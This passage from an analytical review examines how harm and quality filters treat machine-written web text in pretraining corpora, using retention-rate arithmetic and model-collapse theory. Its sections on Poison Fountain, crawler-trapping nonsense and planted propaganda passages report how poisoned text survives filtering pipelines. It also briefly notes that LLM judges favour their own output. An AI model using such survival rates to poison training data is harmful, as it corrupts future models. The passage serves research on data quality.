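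All five services, including Perspective, flagged a smaller share of the harmless texts in ToxiGen than in any of the three human-written collections. The collections differ in source, labelling and style, so this doesn't prove that the services are less likely to flag machine-written text. But if they treated machine authorship as a sign of hate, one would expect the share to be larger in ToxiGen.

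Hartmann and colleagues read 928 false alarms from ToxiGen and HateXplain to find out what kinds of harmless text the services flag. Counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms. Descriptive statements and neutral mentions of a group together made up from 22% (Perspective) to 53% (Google). Other false alarms involved slurs that members of a group had reclaimed.

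These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the services flag counter-speech. If counter-speech is rare in the two collections, the services could be flagging most of it even though it makes up only 6% to 9% of the false alarms. The researchers also judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms, depending on the service, were hateful and had been mislabeled.

### Ordinary machine-written pages

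None of these experiments tested a harm filter for training data on matched human-written and machine-written web pages. A researcher could do this by adapting the paraphrase test that Su, Zhuo and colleagues used on news. They would take pages that people have labelled harmless, have a model paraphrase them, and compare how many originals and paraphrases the filter removes. Until someone does this, the evidence on ordinary machine-written pages is indirect, and there is more of it for some kinds of page than for others.

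The false alarms in the audit show that filters over-react to counter-speech and neutral reporting, but the texts were short and many were human-written. HarmFormer has similar trouble with whole web pages that report on hate. A machine-written summary of a riot or a terrorist attack would run the same risk of a false alarm as a human-written one, and no result here shows that its risk is greater.

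One experiment comes closer to testing machine-written summaries of violent events. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which GPT wrote 3,309 synopses of popular American television shows and OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial portion of them. The rate varied by genre. The service might flag human-written synopses of the same crime dramas just as often, in which case the flags would be due to the subject matter rather than machine authorship.

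A page that tells people with type 1 diabetes never to stop insulin during a fast shares most of its words with a page that says they can. A classifier that has learned the vocabulary of the dangerous claim may flag the warning too. Machine authorship would make this worse if a developer had a model write the dangerous training examples and took the harmless ones from older web pages, because machine-written safety advice would then resemble the dangerous examples in both topic and style. This is plausible, given how strongly a similar imbalance affected the fake-news detectors, but it is untested for harm filters.

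Many web pages quote a chatbot's refusal to write something hateful or explain how to make a weapon. Such a refusal mentions the harm without helping anyone carry it out, so a classifier that relies on vocabulary might flag it. HateBench's error rates don't cover this kind of text, because Shen and colleagues excluded refusals.

Refusals could also become a shortcut by accident. Wan and colleagues found that their Llama model often refused to rewrite items it identified as misinformation. If a developer used a model to rewrite harmful texts for a training set and left the refusals in, they would carry the "harmful" label. Models seldom refuse to rewrite harmless texts, so the classifier could learn to treat "I cannot" followed by a mention of harm as a sign of harm. It might then remove harmless articles about how chatbots behave.

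## Do quality classifiers favour machine-written pages?

A quality classifier can pick up on authorship, as the fake-news detectors did. If its examples of good text are mostly machine-written and its examples of ordinary web text are mostly human-written, it may learn to treat the style of language models as a sign of quality. Several quality classifiers have training examples that at least partly fit this description.

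### How a quality classifier scores a page

Developers usually start with a small set of text that they consider good, such as encyclopedia articles, and a sample of ordinary crawled pages. They train a classifier to tell the two apart, run it over the crawl and keep the pages with the highest scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, worked out what this procedure rewards. If the classifier sees equal numbers of examples from both sets and learns perfectly, its score for a page *x* is:

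score(*x*) = p_good(*x*) / (p_good(*x*) + p_crawl(*x*))

Here p_good(*x*) is the probability of finding such a page in the good set, and p_crawl(*x*) is the probability of finding it in the crawl. Dividing both by p_crawl(*x*) shows that the ranking depends only on the ratio p_good(*x*) / p_crawl(*x*). A page ranks high if it is typical of the good set and unusual for the crawl. It can closely resemble the good set and still rank low if the crawl is full of similar pages.

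The ratio also determines how much a stylistic habit affects a page's score. Suppose that 30% of the good texts end with a summary, compared with 5% of crawled pages. A closing summary then multiplies a page's odds of belonging to the good set by 6. If language models spread the habit until 15% of crawled pages have it, a classifier trained on the new crawl would multiply the odds by only 2, while one trained on the old crawl would still multiply them by 6.

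A preference for machine style should therefore be strongest when the good examples are machine-written and the web examples are old. DCLM, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, may be such a case. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), DCLM's pool of raw pages dates from before 2023 and probably contains little machine-written text. So experiments that filter this pool show little about how the filters treat machine-written pages.

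### Where the examples of good text come from

Language models contributed to the training of all five classifiers below, either by writing examples or by rating web pages.

| Classifier | Text it learned to score high | Text it learned to score low |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and answers largely written by GPT-4, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | General web text |
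| GneissWeb | 190,000 texts by a Mixtral model and 10,000 web pages that a larger Mixtral model rated highly | 200,000 web pages that the larger model rated low |
| SynRank | Machine-written texts, machine-translated into the target language | Unfiltered web pages in that language |
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages that Llama 3 rated high for educational value | Web pages that Llama 3 rated low |
| Gaperon | Web pages that Llama 3.1 rated high for general quality | Web pages that Llama 3.1 rated low |

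DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a simple method that scores a page mostly by which words and short phrases it contains. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how the classifier's developers tried different sets of good examples and compared the results on benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. The set that did best included the machine-written examples, although the developers hadn't set out to find machine-like pages.

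Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained their own classifier for IBM's *GneissWeb* corpus, taking 95% of the good examples from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by Mixtral. If 2% of the low-rated web pages were also machine-written, a classifier that recognised authorship perfectly would multiply a machine-written page's odds of being rated good by almost 50 (95/2). No word-based classifier recognises authorship that well, and Cosmopedia also differs from the low-rated pages in topic and tidiness. Still, nothing in this training set would teach the classifier that machine-written text can be poor.

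Emami Gohari and colleagues combined this classifier with DCLM's and with rules on readability and other features. Together these steps kept about 10 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. A filter that keeps two-thirds of its input can't change the machine-written share nearly as much as one that keeps a tenth.

In *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained SynRank to tell good text from bad. For the good examples, they used a model to translate Cosmopedia into six languages in which enough good text is hard to find, including Thai and Swahili. The bad examples were noisy web pages. The labels therefore match authorship exactly, so a classifier could do well just by recognising machine translation.

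The pages that SynRank selected didn't seem to have the weaknesses of the translations, though. On a reasoning test that Zhu and colleagues use to measure fluency, models trained directly on the translations scored 55.9% on average. Models trained on SynRank's selection scored 58.1%, the same as models trained on unfiltered pages. The filter may have selected pages mainly by subject matter, or the web pages may have included little machine-translated text.

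For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face instead had Llama 3 rate 500,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. At a threshold of 3, the classifier's F1 was 0.82 against Llama's ratings. Applying that threshold removed 92% of FineWeb, a corpus that had already passed rule-based filters.

The rated examples are web pages of every kind, so the labels don't depend directly on authorship. The classifier could learn to prefer machine style only if Llama rates pages written that way too highly, or if educational pages and machine-written pages share features.

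### What the filters select

If filters simply picked pages that resemble their good examples, a filter built from machine-written examples would fill a corpus with machine-like text. Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether filters pick pages this way. They built filters from several sets of good examples, applied each to the web corpus RedPajama-V2 at different levels of strictness, and trained small language models on the filtered text.

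Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on school science questions but often made them worse at predicting the good examples themselves. One set of these examples, OpenOrca, consists of 3 million texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Models trained on the strictest selections for OpenOrca predicted its texts worse than models trained on the unfiltered corpus did.

The ratio explains this, because a strict filter favours pages unlike the rest of the crawl, even if they resemble the good set somewhat less. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this with KnowledgePile, a set of scientific blogs and papers, which they split into tenths by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, the models got better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which is more like ordinary web text.

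The 2026 version of the paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, adds that models trained on filtered web pages can outperform models trained on the good set, even when the good set is large enough. Much of a filter's benefit therefore seems to come from removing noisy pages.

These results weaken the simplest argument that quality filters favour machine-written pages, since a filter with GPT-written examples didn't produce a more GPT-like corpus. However, RedPajama-V2 came out in 2023, so it held few machine-written pages for the filter to find. The same filter could behave differently on a crawl that is a quarter machine-written. Filters that remove noise might also favour machine-written pages, because fluent, well-punctuated prose has little of the clutter they reject.

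A test for the Gaperon models shows more directly how the choice of examples affects which documents pass a filter. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 FineWeb documents. Fifteen questions came from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ten from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science). The team then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

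DCLM's classifier scored every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high, though less consistently, while Gaperon's own classifier did not noticeably raise their ranking. If a developer used DCLM's classifier to keep only the top 5% of pages, leaked MMLU and GSM8K questions would be 20 times as common in the filtered corpus as in the original.

Godey and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' training. OpenHermes and the Reddit forum, like the benchmarks, are full of short questions with direct answers. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama was prompted to rate pages on their usefulness in teaching, which would favour exam questions. Gaperon's classifier also learned from a Llama model's ratings, but the prompt covered accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness. The prompt therefore seems to matter more than the use of a model as rater.

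People wrote most of the questions in these benchmarks, so the test measures a preference for a format, not for machine authorship. But chatbots' answers share parts of that format, so a page that lists questions with short, direct answers might benefit from the preference whether a chatbot or a person wrote it.

A filter's selection criteria leave detectable traces in the text it keeps. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (2024), a classifier identified which of three filtered web corpora a passage came from with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Although the corpora were produced with similar rules, they differed in format, vocabulary and content. A classifier could also tell apart text written by language models trained on DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and a third corpus, with 89% accuracy. If a filter favoured a machine-like style,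 models trained on the pages it selected would probably pick up some of that style.

### From retention rates to the share of a corpus

How much a filter changes the machine-written share depends on two retention rates. Let *m* be the share of pages that are machine-written just before the filter, *a* the share of those that the filter keeps, and *b* the share of human-written pages that it keeps. Of all the pages, a share *am* is machine-written and survives, and a share *b*(1 − *m*) is human-written and survives. The machine-written share after filtering is therefore:

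m′ = *am* / (*am* + *b*(1 − *m*))

At the August 2026 share of 24%, a sample of 1,000 pages would contain 240 machine-written and 760 human-written pages. If a quality filter keeps 20% of the machine-written pages and 10% of the human-written ones, 48 and 76 remain, and the machine-written share rises to 38.7%. If it keeps only 5% of the machine-written pages and still 10% of the others, 12 and 76 remain, and the share falls to 13.6%. These retention rates are illustrative, and whether real filters raise or lower the share has to be measured.

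The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

m′ / (1 − m′) = (*a* / *b*) × *m* / (1 − *m*)

The filter's effect on the share depends only on the ratio *a*/*b*, not on how strict the filter is overall. The share after filtering depends far more on this ratio than on the exact starting share. With *a*/*b* = 2, the interval of 22.9% to 24.4% that Visokay and colleagues give for the crawl becomes 37.3% to 39.2% after filtering. Changing *a*/*b* from 2 to 0.5 lowers the filtered share from 38.7% to 13.6%.

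For a pipeline like Olmo 3's, which repeats its best pages, *a* and *b* should be the average number of copies per page. Two filters could keep the same pages and still produce different shares of machine-written text, if one repeats the top tier seven times and that tier has an unusually high share of it.

When a quality filter keeps a fixed share of pages, keeping more machine-written pages means keeping fewer human-written ones, as with harm filters that cut by rank. Suppose a filter keeps the top 10% of all pages and is twice as likely to keep a machine-written page as a human-written one. It then keeps 16.1% of machine-written pages and 8.1% of human-written ones. That is nearly a fifth fewer human-written pages than it would keep if both kinds were equally likely to pass.

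A stricter cut-off can increase *a*/*b* even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose scores follow a bell curve for both kinds of page, and machine-written pages score half a standard deviation higher on average. A cut-off that keeps 30% of human-written pages then keeps 49% of machine-written ones, raising the machine-written share from 24% to 34%. A cut-off that keeps only 3% of human-written pages keeps 8.4% of machine-written ones, raising that share from 24% to 47%.

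How strict a filter should be depends on how much computing power goes into training. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, small training runs did best on the top 3% of the text, and the researchers expect runs with a thousand times as much computing power to do best on the top 30%. They used a different classifier, which ranks pages by similarity to benchmarks. If the pattern holds for other filters, developers of large models have a reason to use looser cut-offs, which would also limit any bias towards machine-written text.

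A classifier can even favour machine style and still lower the machine-written share, because machine-written text is most common on commercial sites. In this illustrative example, the filter keeps machine-written pages 1.5 times as often as human-written pages of the same type:

| Type of page | Share of human-written pages | Kept if human-written | Share of machine-written pages | Kept if machine-written |
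|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and services | 50% | 2% | 80% | 3% |
| Explanatory articles | 50% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 11% | 100% | 8.4% |

The filter lowers the machine-written share of the corpus from 24% to 19.4%, because most machine-written pages advertise something and the filter drops nearly all advertising. Among explanatory articles alone, the machine-written share rises.

The overall rates determine what is in the corpus, while the rates within each type show whether the classifier rewards machine style.

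### What researchers have measured

No published study covered here reports *a* and *b* for ordinary web pages of known authorship. In 2024, Hugging Face made an early attempt to track machine-written text by counting phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", in each Common Crawl snapshot. Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply.

Hugging Face counted phrases typical of ChatGPT to find out why models trained on the latest snapshots did so well. The count didn't settle the question, but it suggested that the extra machine-written text wasn't drastically harming small models. Because people also use these phrases and many ChatGPT texts contain none of them, the count can show a trend in machine-written text but not what share of the total it makes up.

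The count also covered whole snapshots without separating kept pages from dropped ones. Because FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are both public, researchers could compare how common the phrases are before and after the educational filter. An AI-text detector would be a better measure than the phrases, provided its error rates are the same for kept and dropped pages. A detector that wrongly flags formal prose would make the filter look biased towards machine-written pages, since the filter also selects formal prose.

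The best-controlled evidence comes from rewriting existing pages. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen 2.5, a large open model, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three educational classifiers then scored both versions. The last column gives the share of pages that originally scored 2 or lower but reached the usual threshold of 3 after rewriting.

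| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Average scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose in all 26 subject areas tested. The paper's abstract gives 7% instead of 6% for this classifier, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

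A few percent is a large change for this filter, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8% of FineWeb. If rewriting brings in another 6% of pages and pushes none out, the retention rate rises from 8% to 14%, so *a*/*b* is about 1.75. In a pool that is 24% machine-written, that ratio would raise the machine-written share to about 36%. This rough estimate is probably too high even for rewritten pages, because some pages must also lose points when a model rewrites them.

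The experiment holds each page's content roughly constant, which no comparison of separate collections can do, but it changes style and authorship together. Scores might rise just as much if a human editor turned the same pages into encyclopedia entries, and they might fall if a model rewrote the pages as sales copy. Testing both cases would separate the effect of style from the effect of authorship.

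Rewriting may also remove clutter. The three classifiers process at most 512 tokens, so removing clutter could fit more of the useful content within that limit.

The wellness site's fasting article would probably also score higher after its encyclopedia-style rewrite, false sentence included.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to Llama 3.1, the language model that supplies the ratings. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the same instructions as the model, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower. The researchers had picked the documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for typical pages.

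*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) appears to measure *a* and *b* directly. It studies Poison Fountain, a service that supplies crawlers with fluent generated text containing deliberate errors. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of this text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the raw crawl. Taken at face value, these figures make *a*/*b* about 3.8, which would raise a machine-written share of 24% to 55%.

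That ratio can't hold for machine-written pages in general, which must pass less often than Poison Fountain's text. The English pages came from crawls in the first half of 2026, so many were machine-written. If 30% were, and the classifier passed 42.6% of those, the machine-written pages that passed would make up 12.8% of all the English pages, but only 11.2% passed in total.

The service's text is also unusual. Most of it reads like technical documentation, a style that DCLM's classifier may score highly whoever writes it. Zhang and colleagues collected real technical documentation of similar length but don't report how much of it passed this classifier. That figure would help separate the effect of style from that of authorship. One published sample looks like an ordinary baseball report with a false team name, so some of the text may be altered human writing.

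FineWeb-Edu's classifier showed a much smaller difference. It gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb documents, both far below the threshold of 3.

### Search models and language models as judges

Some search models rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and language models that judge text sometimes rate their own output above other text. Quality classifiers could have a similar bias, but this evidence is indirect because neither kind of model was filtering a training corpus.

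Of the quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's has the closest link to search. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Developers commonly use such models for search, and Hugging Face left this one unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer on top. If the embedding captures machine style, the scoring layer can use it, but will do so only if that style helps predict Llama's ratings. Unlike a search model, the classifier scores pages without a user's query.

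If a language model overrates its own output, classifiers trained on its ratings might learn to do the same. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, learned from Llama's ratings, so it might favour pages that Llama models wrote. But machine-written pages come from many models, so this bias would favour only some of them. It also can't explain the higher scores in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment, because Qwen rewrote the pages, while the three classifiers learned from ratings by Llama, Mixtral and Nemotron models. A better explanation is something the rewritten pages share, such as their encyclopedic style.

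### Fluent nonsense and planted text

Filters reject some fluent text, despite what the rewriting results might suggest. Zhang and colleagues found this when they rebuilt three public filtering pipelines and ran several kinds of generated text through them from start to finish.

One kind of page came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. It picks each word based on which words tend to follow one another in sample text, so the phrases sound natural but the page as a whole makes no sense. This method is much older and cruder than a language model, so these pages don't count as machine-written in the sense used here. They test whether natural-sounding phrases are enough to satisfy a quality classifier.

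The first row of the table is calculated from published figures. The three pipelines kept 8.7%, 15.3% and 0.2% of all raw pages, and 28.1% of raw pages were in English. Since the pipelines keep only English text, dividing each pipeline's figure by 28.1% gives the approximate survival rate of an English page.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages from the raw crawl | 31% | 54% | 0.7% |
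| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Archived pages of Nepenthes nonsense | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |

FineWeb's pipeline kept only 3.0% of the archived nonsense, about a tenth of the rate for English pages. The pipeline has no trained quality classifier. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a combination of an address list, a language filter, deduplication and rules about features such as repetition and punctuation. Almost all of the nonsense passed one widely used set of rules, because its words and symbols have normal frequencies, but it failed FineWeb's own additional rules.

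A search of the released FineWeb corpus supports the 3.0% figure. Zhang and colleagues looked through two crawls that had captured 36 of these nonsense pages and found one in the corpus, about the number expected at a rate of 3.0%.

The table also shows that Poison Fountain's text survives less often than English pages do in all three pipelines. Zhang and colleagues note that it survives FineWeb and C4 more often than the raw crawl does, and that most of the raw crawl isn't in English.

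Most of the losses come from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. The rule also removes real technical documentation, of which FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3%. A text can score well with a trained classifier and still fail a simple rule elsewhere in the pipeline, so measuring one filter doesn't show how much text the whole pipeline keeps.

The DCLM column looks odd because nonsense survived more often than real English pages. The rates for English pages and Poison Fountain's text are based on only a few surviving documents, and the rebuilt pipeline kept 1.2% of FineWeb documents, which had already passed another developer's filters. These rates are too low to be good evidence about DCLM's classifier, which passed 11.2% of English pages on its own.

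FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the pages from another maze of nonsense, built by a blogger, and C4's kept 63.6%. Since neither maze made sense, the difference between 3.0% and 69.1% came mainly from page format. The blogger's pages passed every rule about form, and only the removal of near-copies and DCLM's trained quality classifier rejected any of them.

Errors in coherent text are harder for these filters to catch. Three people checked 158 of Poison Fountain's prose documents and found a false claim, broken logic or a similar defect in 70% of them. None of the pipelines removed the text because of those defects.

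In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tracked pages with short planted passages through filters from Olmo 3. Rules about form kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three stages. Comparable pages with their original text survived at 7.2%, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant.

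The planted passages averaged fewer than 40 words, so each page's quality score depended mostly on the text around them. The experiment therefore can't provide a value of *a* for pages written entirely by a language model. As in the published counts for Olmo 3, most of the pages removed were removed by the rules about form, which eliminated 71% of the pages before the quality classifier ran.

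## The argument that filtering and machine-written text form a narrowing loop

According to the loop argument, the effect of a filter that favours machine-written pages compounds. Models trained on the filtered corpus write part of the next crawl, a similar filter selects from it, and each round leaves less variety than the last. If this is right, even a small bias in today's filters could have a large effect after several generations of models.

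The argument needs five premises:

1. Machine-written text enters the crawl.
2. Filters keep a narrower slice of the crawl than they receive.
3. Models trained on that slice write less varied text.
4. That text returns to the web, where later crawls collect it.
5. New human text doesn't make up for the lost variety.

Narrowing here means a fall in the variety of topics, styles or viewpoints in a corpus. Most of the relevant research is on model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety when developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones. Many of those experiments have no filter, and hardly any use web pages.

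### Where each premise could fail

Machine-written text clearly enters the crawl, where it makes up roughly a quarter of pages. But Common Crawl still holds its old snapshots, so developers who want to avoid machine-written text can train on pages from before 2022, though those pages contain no information about later events.

Lucy and colleagues found that filters remove some kinds of human-written page far more often than others, but part of what filters remove is noise. Removing spam leaves a corpus with fewer kinds of page, but few people would miss the spam. Whether a filter has narrowed a corpus therefore depends on what one measures.

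*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites experiments in which training on machine-written text made models' output less varied in words, sentence structure and meaning over successive generations. Those models learned from model output rather than from a filtered web. A model's writing also depends on its later training and on what people ask for, and a model trained on a fairly narrow corpus can still write in many styles on request. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a fixed model that repeatedly processes its own output, and leaves open the possibility that sentences become more varied even then.

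The text that returns to the web isn't a random sample of what models produce. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that people or institutions select machine-written text before it persists. They also add information to it. The owner of the dog-walking service in Louisville has to tell the model which streets the service covers and what it charges, which no earlier model could have supplied. But selection by people can also speed up narrowing if site owners usually pick the most conventional of several drafts.

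The argument's weakest premise is that new human text doesn't offset the loss. About three-quarters of crawled pages are still human-written, and in most theories of collapse, a steady supply of human data keeps models stable. A defender can reply that filters cut human text too, so the supply that reaches a model is already narrower than what people write. The size of each effect matters, and a simple calculation helps to separate them.

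### A toy case

Suppose that one number describes each page, such as how formal it is, and that human-written pages follow a bell curve with variance 1. A model learns this curve and writes new pages from it. A filter then drops every page more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average, which removes about 13% of pages, and developers fit the next model's curve to the rest. The share of the variance that survives the cut is:

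1 − 2*c*φ(*c*) / *P*

Here *c* is the cut-off in standard deviations, φ(*c*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and *P* is the share of pages the filter keeps. With *c* = 1.5, this gives 1 − (2 × 1.5 × 0.1295) / 0.866, or 0.55. If each model trains only on the filtered output of the previous one, the variance falls to 0.55 after one generation, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three.

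Now suppose that 76% of each generation's training text is fresh, unfiltered human text, and that only the other 24% is filtered machine-written text. Then:

new variance = 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.55 × old variance

The variance settles where the old and new values are equal, at 0.76 / (1 − 0.24 × 0.55), or about 0.88. It falls almost to that level in one generation and then stops falling. With fresh human text, the variance therefore drops slightly once instead of collapsing.

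Real filters also cut human text. If the filter cuts the human text once, also at 1.5 standard deviations, that text has a variance of 0.55 before any machine-written text is added. With 24% machine-written text, the variance then settles near 0.48. As a measure of rare text, the table also shows the share of a model's output that would lie more than two of the original standard deviations from the average.

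| Training text | Variance | Rare text in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Human, unfiltered | 1.00 | 4.6% |
| 76% human, unfiltered; 24% machine-written, filtered | 0.88 | 3.3% |
| Human, filtered | 0.55 | 0.7% |
| 76% human, filtered; 24% machine-written, filtered | 0.48 | 0.4% |
| Machine-written only, filtered, after three generations | 0.17 | 0.0001% |

Most of the narrowing here comes from filtering the human text, which multiplies the variance by 0.55. The loop then multiplies the result by 0.88, giving a final variance of 0.48. The loop would narrow the text as much as the filter does only if the machine-written share reached about 64%. A quality classifier that raises that share to 39%, as in the earlier example, would lower the final variance to 0.43.

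Several assumptions affect these numbers:

- **The cut moves with the text.** The filter always removes the same share of machine-written pages, like a threshold set by rank. If it always cut at the original points, the variance with only machine-written text would be 0.37 after three generations instead of 0.17.
- **The filter removes both extremes.** A quality filter mostly removes low scores, which would also shift the average.
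- **One number describes a page.** Real text varies in many ways, and a filter narrows mainly those related to its score. Choosing pages for formality may hardly affect the variety of topics.
- **Samples are unlimited.** Each new curve has exactly the variance of the text behind it.
- **Models learn a smooth bell curve.** The fitted curve puts back some pages beyond the cut, which is why filtered text still leads to a little rare output.
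- **People keep writing as before.** If they start to imitate language models, the variance of fresh human text will fall as well.

The example also fixes the shares at 76% and 24% after filtering, and all its machine-written text comes from the latest model. A real crawl would include pages by older models, whose output in this example is at least as varied as the latest model's.

### Replacing old data and adding to it

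Research on model collapse began with the error that comes from learning from a limited sample, which the toy case leaves out. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes the best-known result, from Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who fitted a bell curve to a sample, drew a new sample of the same size from that curve, fitted another curve to it, and so on. Over many generations, the fitted average can drift arbitrarily far from the true one while the variance shrinks towards zero, even without a filter.

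Xu and colleagues treat each generation as a step in a random walk. For a curve with a known average and samples of size *n*, they show that the expected squared error of the variance after *T* generations is:

((1 + 2/*n*)^*T* − 1) × (true variance)²

This grows without limit, yet the probability that the variance is close to zero approaches 1. Both can be true because the variance becomes enormous in a few runs and shrinks in almost all the others.

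In a typical run, the variance falls by about 1/*n* per generation, or 1% for a sample of 100. The filter in the toy case removes 45% of the variance per generation, however large the sample is. Web corpora contain billions of pages, so sampling error should do little harm to common kinds of text, but it could still affect a subject with only a hundred pages. This fits the research surveyed in Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025), in which models lose rare material first while their average performance looks stable.

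In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, each generation's data replaced the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead kept the original human data and added each new model's output to it. In linear regression, a simple statistical method that they could analyse exactly, the error then stayed under control. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, give a matching result for bell curves. When data accumulate, the variance settles on average at this fraction of its starting value:

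sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

With 100 samples per generation, that is 98%. Under replacement, it would eventually fall to zero.

The web is closer to the accumulating case, since old pages stay in the archive and people keep adding new ones. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* reports a broader objection by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may weaken in realistic training. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise notes that the outcome of repeated training depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and the sample size.

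Most of this theory concerns a single model trained on its own output, whereas the web mixes text from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models as a network, with an arrow from each model to those that learn from its output. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. If every model gets information from a stable source, directly or through other models, none of them collapses, however many rounds of training there are.

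A stable source can be natural data or a model that never changes. A model that learns from a stable source can still collapse if it also learns from a model that has none. In one example network, a model that trains only on its own output causes this kind of collapse in a second model. Developers who train on Common Crawl all draw on human text, so the web seems to meet the condition for stability, but the analysis doesn't include a filter that removes part of that text.

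### Selection by preference

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, added a curator to the loop. Their motivating example was an image generator that offers a user four pictures, and only the one the user chooses ends up in a later dataset. In their setup, the curator sees *K* outputs and picks one, and is more likely to pick an output that scores higher on some reward. The next model learns from the picks.

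When *K* is very large, one round changes the frequency of an output *x* as follows:

new frequency(*x*) = old frequency(*x*) × e^reward(*x*) / average of e^reward

Suppose a model writes equal numbers of encyclopedic and chatty pages, and e^reward is twice as high for the encyclopedic ones. The ratio of encyclopedic to chatty pages then doubles every round. It reaches 8 to 1 after three rounds and 1,024 to 1 after ten, so a mild preference is enough to remove almost all chatty pages.

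Ferbach and colleagues prove that if models train only on curated output, their output converges on whatever the curator rewards most. Each round increases the average reward by an amount at least proportional to how much the reward still varies, so the process slows as outputs become equally rewarding. Variety unrelated to the reward can survive. For example, if the curator rewards only style, the final model still covers its original mix of subjects, as long as the top-scoring style was equally common in all of them.

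They illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and dogs. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the images. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal. The second reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A quality classifier could have the same side effect if it is more confident about encyclopedia articles than about forum posts.

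Mixing in real images stabilised the process. When two-thirds of the data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

Their theory also gives a limit on how far such a mixture can drift. Let *m* be the share of curated machine-written text and 1 − *m* the share of unfiltered human text. Picking one output from *K* can make any kind of text at most *K* times as common. If *c* is the largest factor by which any kind can become over-represented compared with human text, then:

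*c* = (1 − *m*) + *mKc*, so *c* = (1 − *m*) / (1 − *mK*)

At a machine-written share of 24%, choosing between two drafts can make a kind of text at most 1.5 times as common as it is in human writing. Choosing among four raises the limit to 19 times, and with five or more the formula gives no limit. These are worst cases, and actual drift could be far smaller. No kind of text can become less than 76% as common as it is in human writing, because unfiltered human text always supplies that much. This lower limit no longer holds if a filter also removes that kind of text from the human pages.

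The curator's taste is fixed in this model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets that taste change in response to what the model produces, as might happen if readers came to expect chatbot prose. The paper lists preference drift and a collapse of diversity as risks, and finds that real data again has a stabilising effect. Its experiments used images, and also news articles with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

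### Verification that prevents collapse

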